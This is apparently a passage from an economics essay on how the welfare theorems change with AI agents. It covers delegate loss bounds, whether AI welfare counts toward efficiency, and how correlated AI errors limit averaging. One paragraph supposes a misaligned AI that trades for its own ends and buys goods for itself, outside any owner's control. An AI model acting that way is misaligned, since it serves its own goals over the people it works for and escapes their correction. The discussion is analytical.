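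If all this holds, the original proof still works when rights are included among the goods. Any change that made somebody better off and nobody worse off would cost more than everything in the economy is worth. Perrier also shows that if a delegate's measure of success never differs from its owner's welfare by more than 5, the owner loses at most 10 by letting it choose. The theorem about misaligned advisers whose biases average out has the same factor of two.

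Whether AI systems are classified as tools or as participants whose welfare counts can change which outcomes are efficient. Suppose a data center uses electricity that could heat homes. If its AI systems are tools, giving the electricity to the homes can make some people better off and nobody worse off. If the systems' welfare counts, the transfer makes them worse off, so leaving the homes cold may be efficient. An economy in which AI systems own everything and people own nothing could also be efficient under this definition.

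A misaligned AI that trades for its own ends, and whose welfare doesn't count, doesn't fit naturally into the scheme, because it isn't a tool and doesn't serve anyone as a delegate should. The proof also fails when such an AI is present, because a division of goods that is better for people could cost more than all their incomes combined and still be possible, by using what the AI had bought for itself. Perrier can treat such a system as a delegate whose goals differ greatly from its owner's, or as a source of externalities, but the theorem then applies only if somebody has corrected its choices or priced the harm.

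### Where numbers help

Of the conditions for perfect competition, having many AI systems helps most with price-taking, as long as the systems don't make similar decisions. Having many systems also averages out independent mistakes, but making the systems less similar soon helps more than adding more of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten systems to a million lowers the variance of the average error only from 55 to 50 percent of a single system's. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 with just ten systems lowers it to 19 percent.

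Having many AI agents does little to make any one of them faithful to its owner, although rival suppliers let the owner switch to another. More competition can increase the harm to people outside a transaction unless a tax or an agreement limits it. It also pushes human wages down toward the cost of the machines that can replace people. Markets cannot determine whose welfare counts or who owns what at the start, and they need an outside power to protect property.
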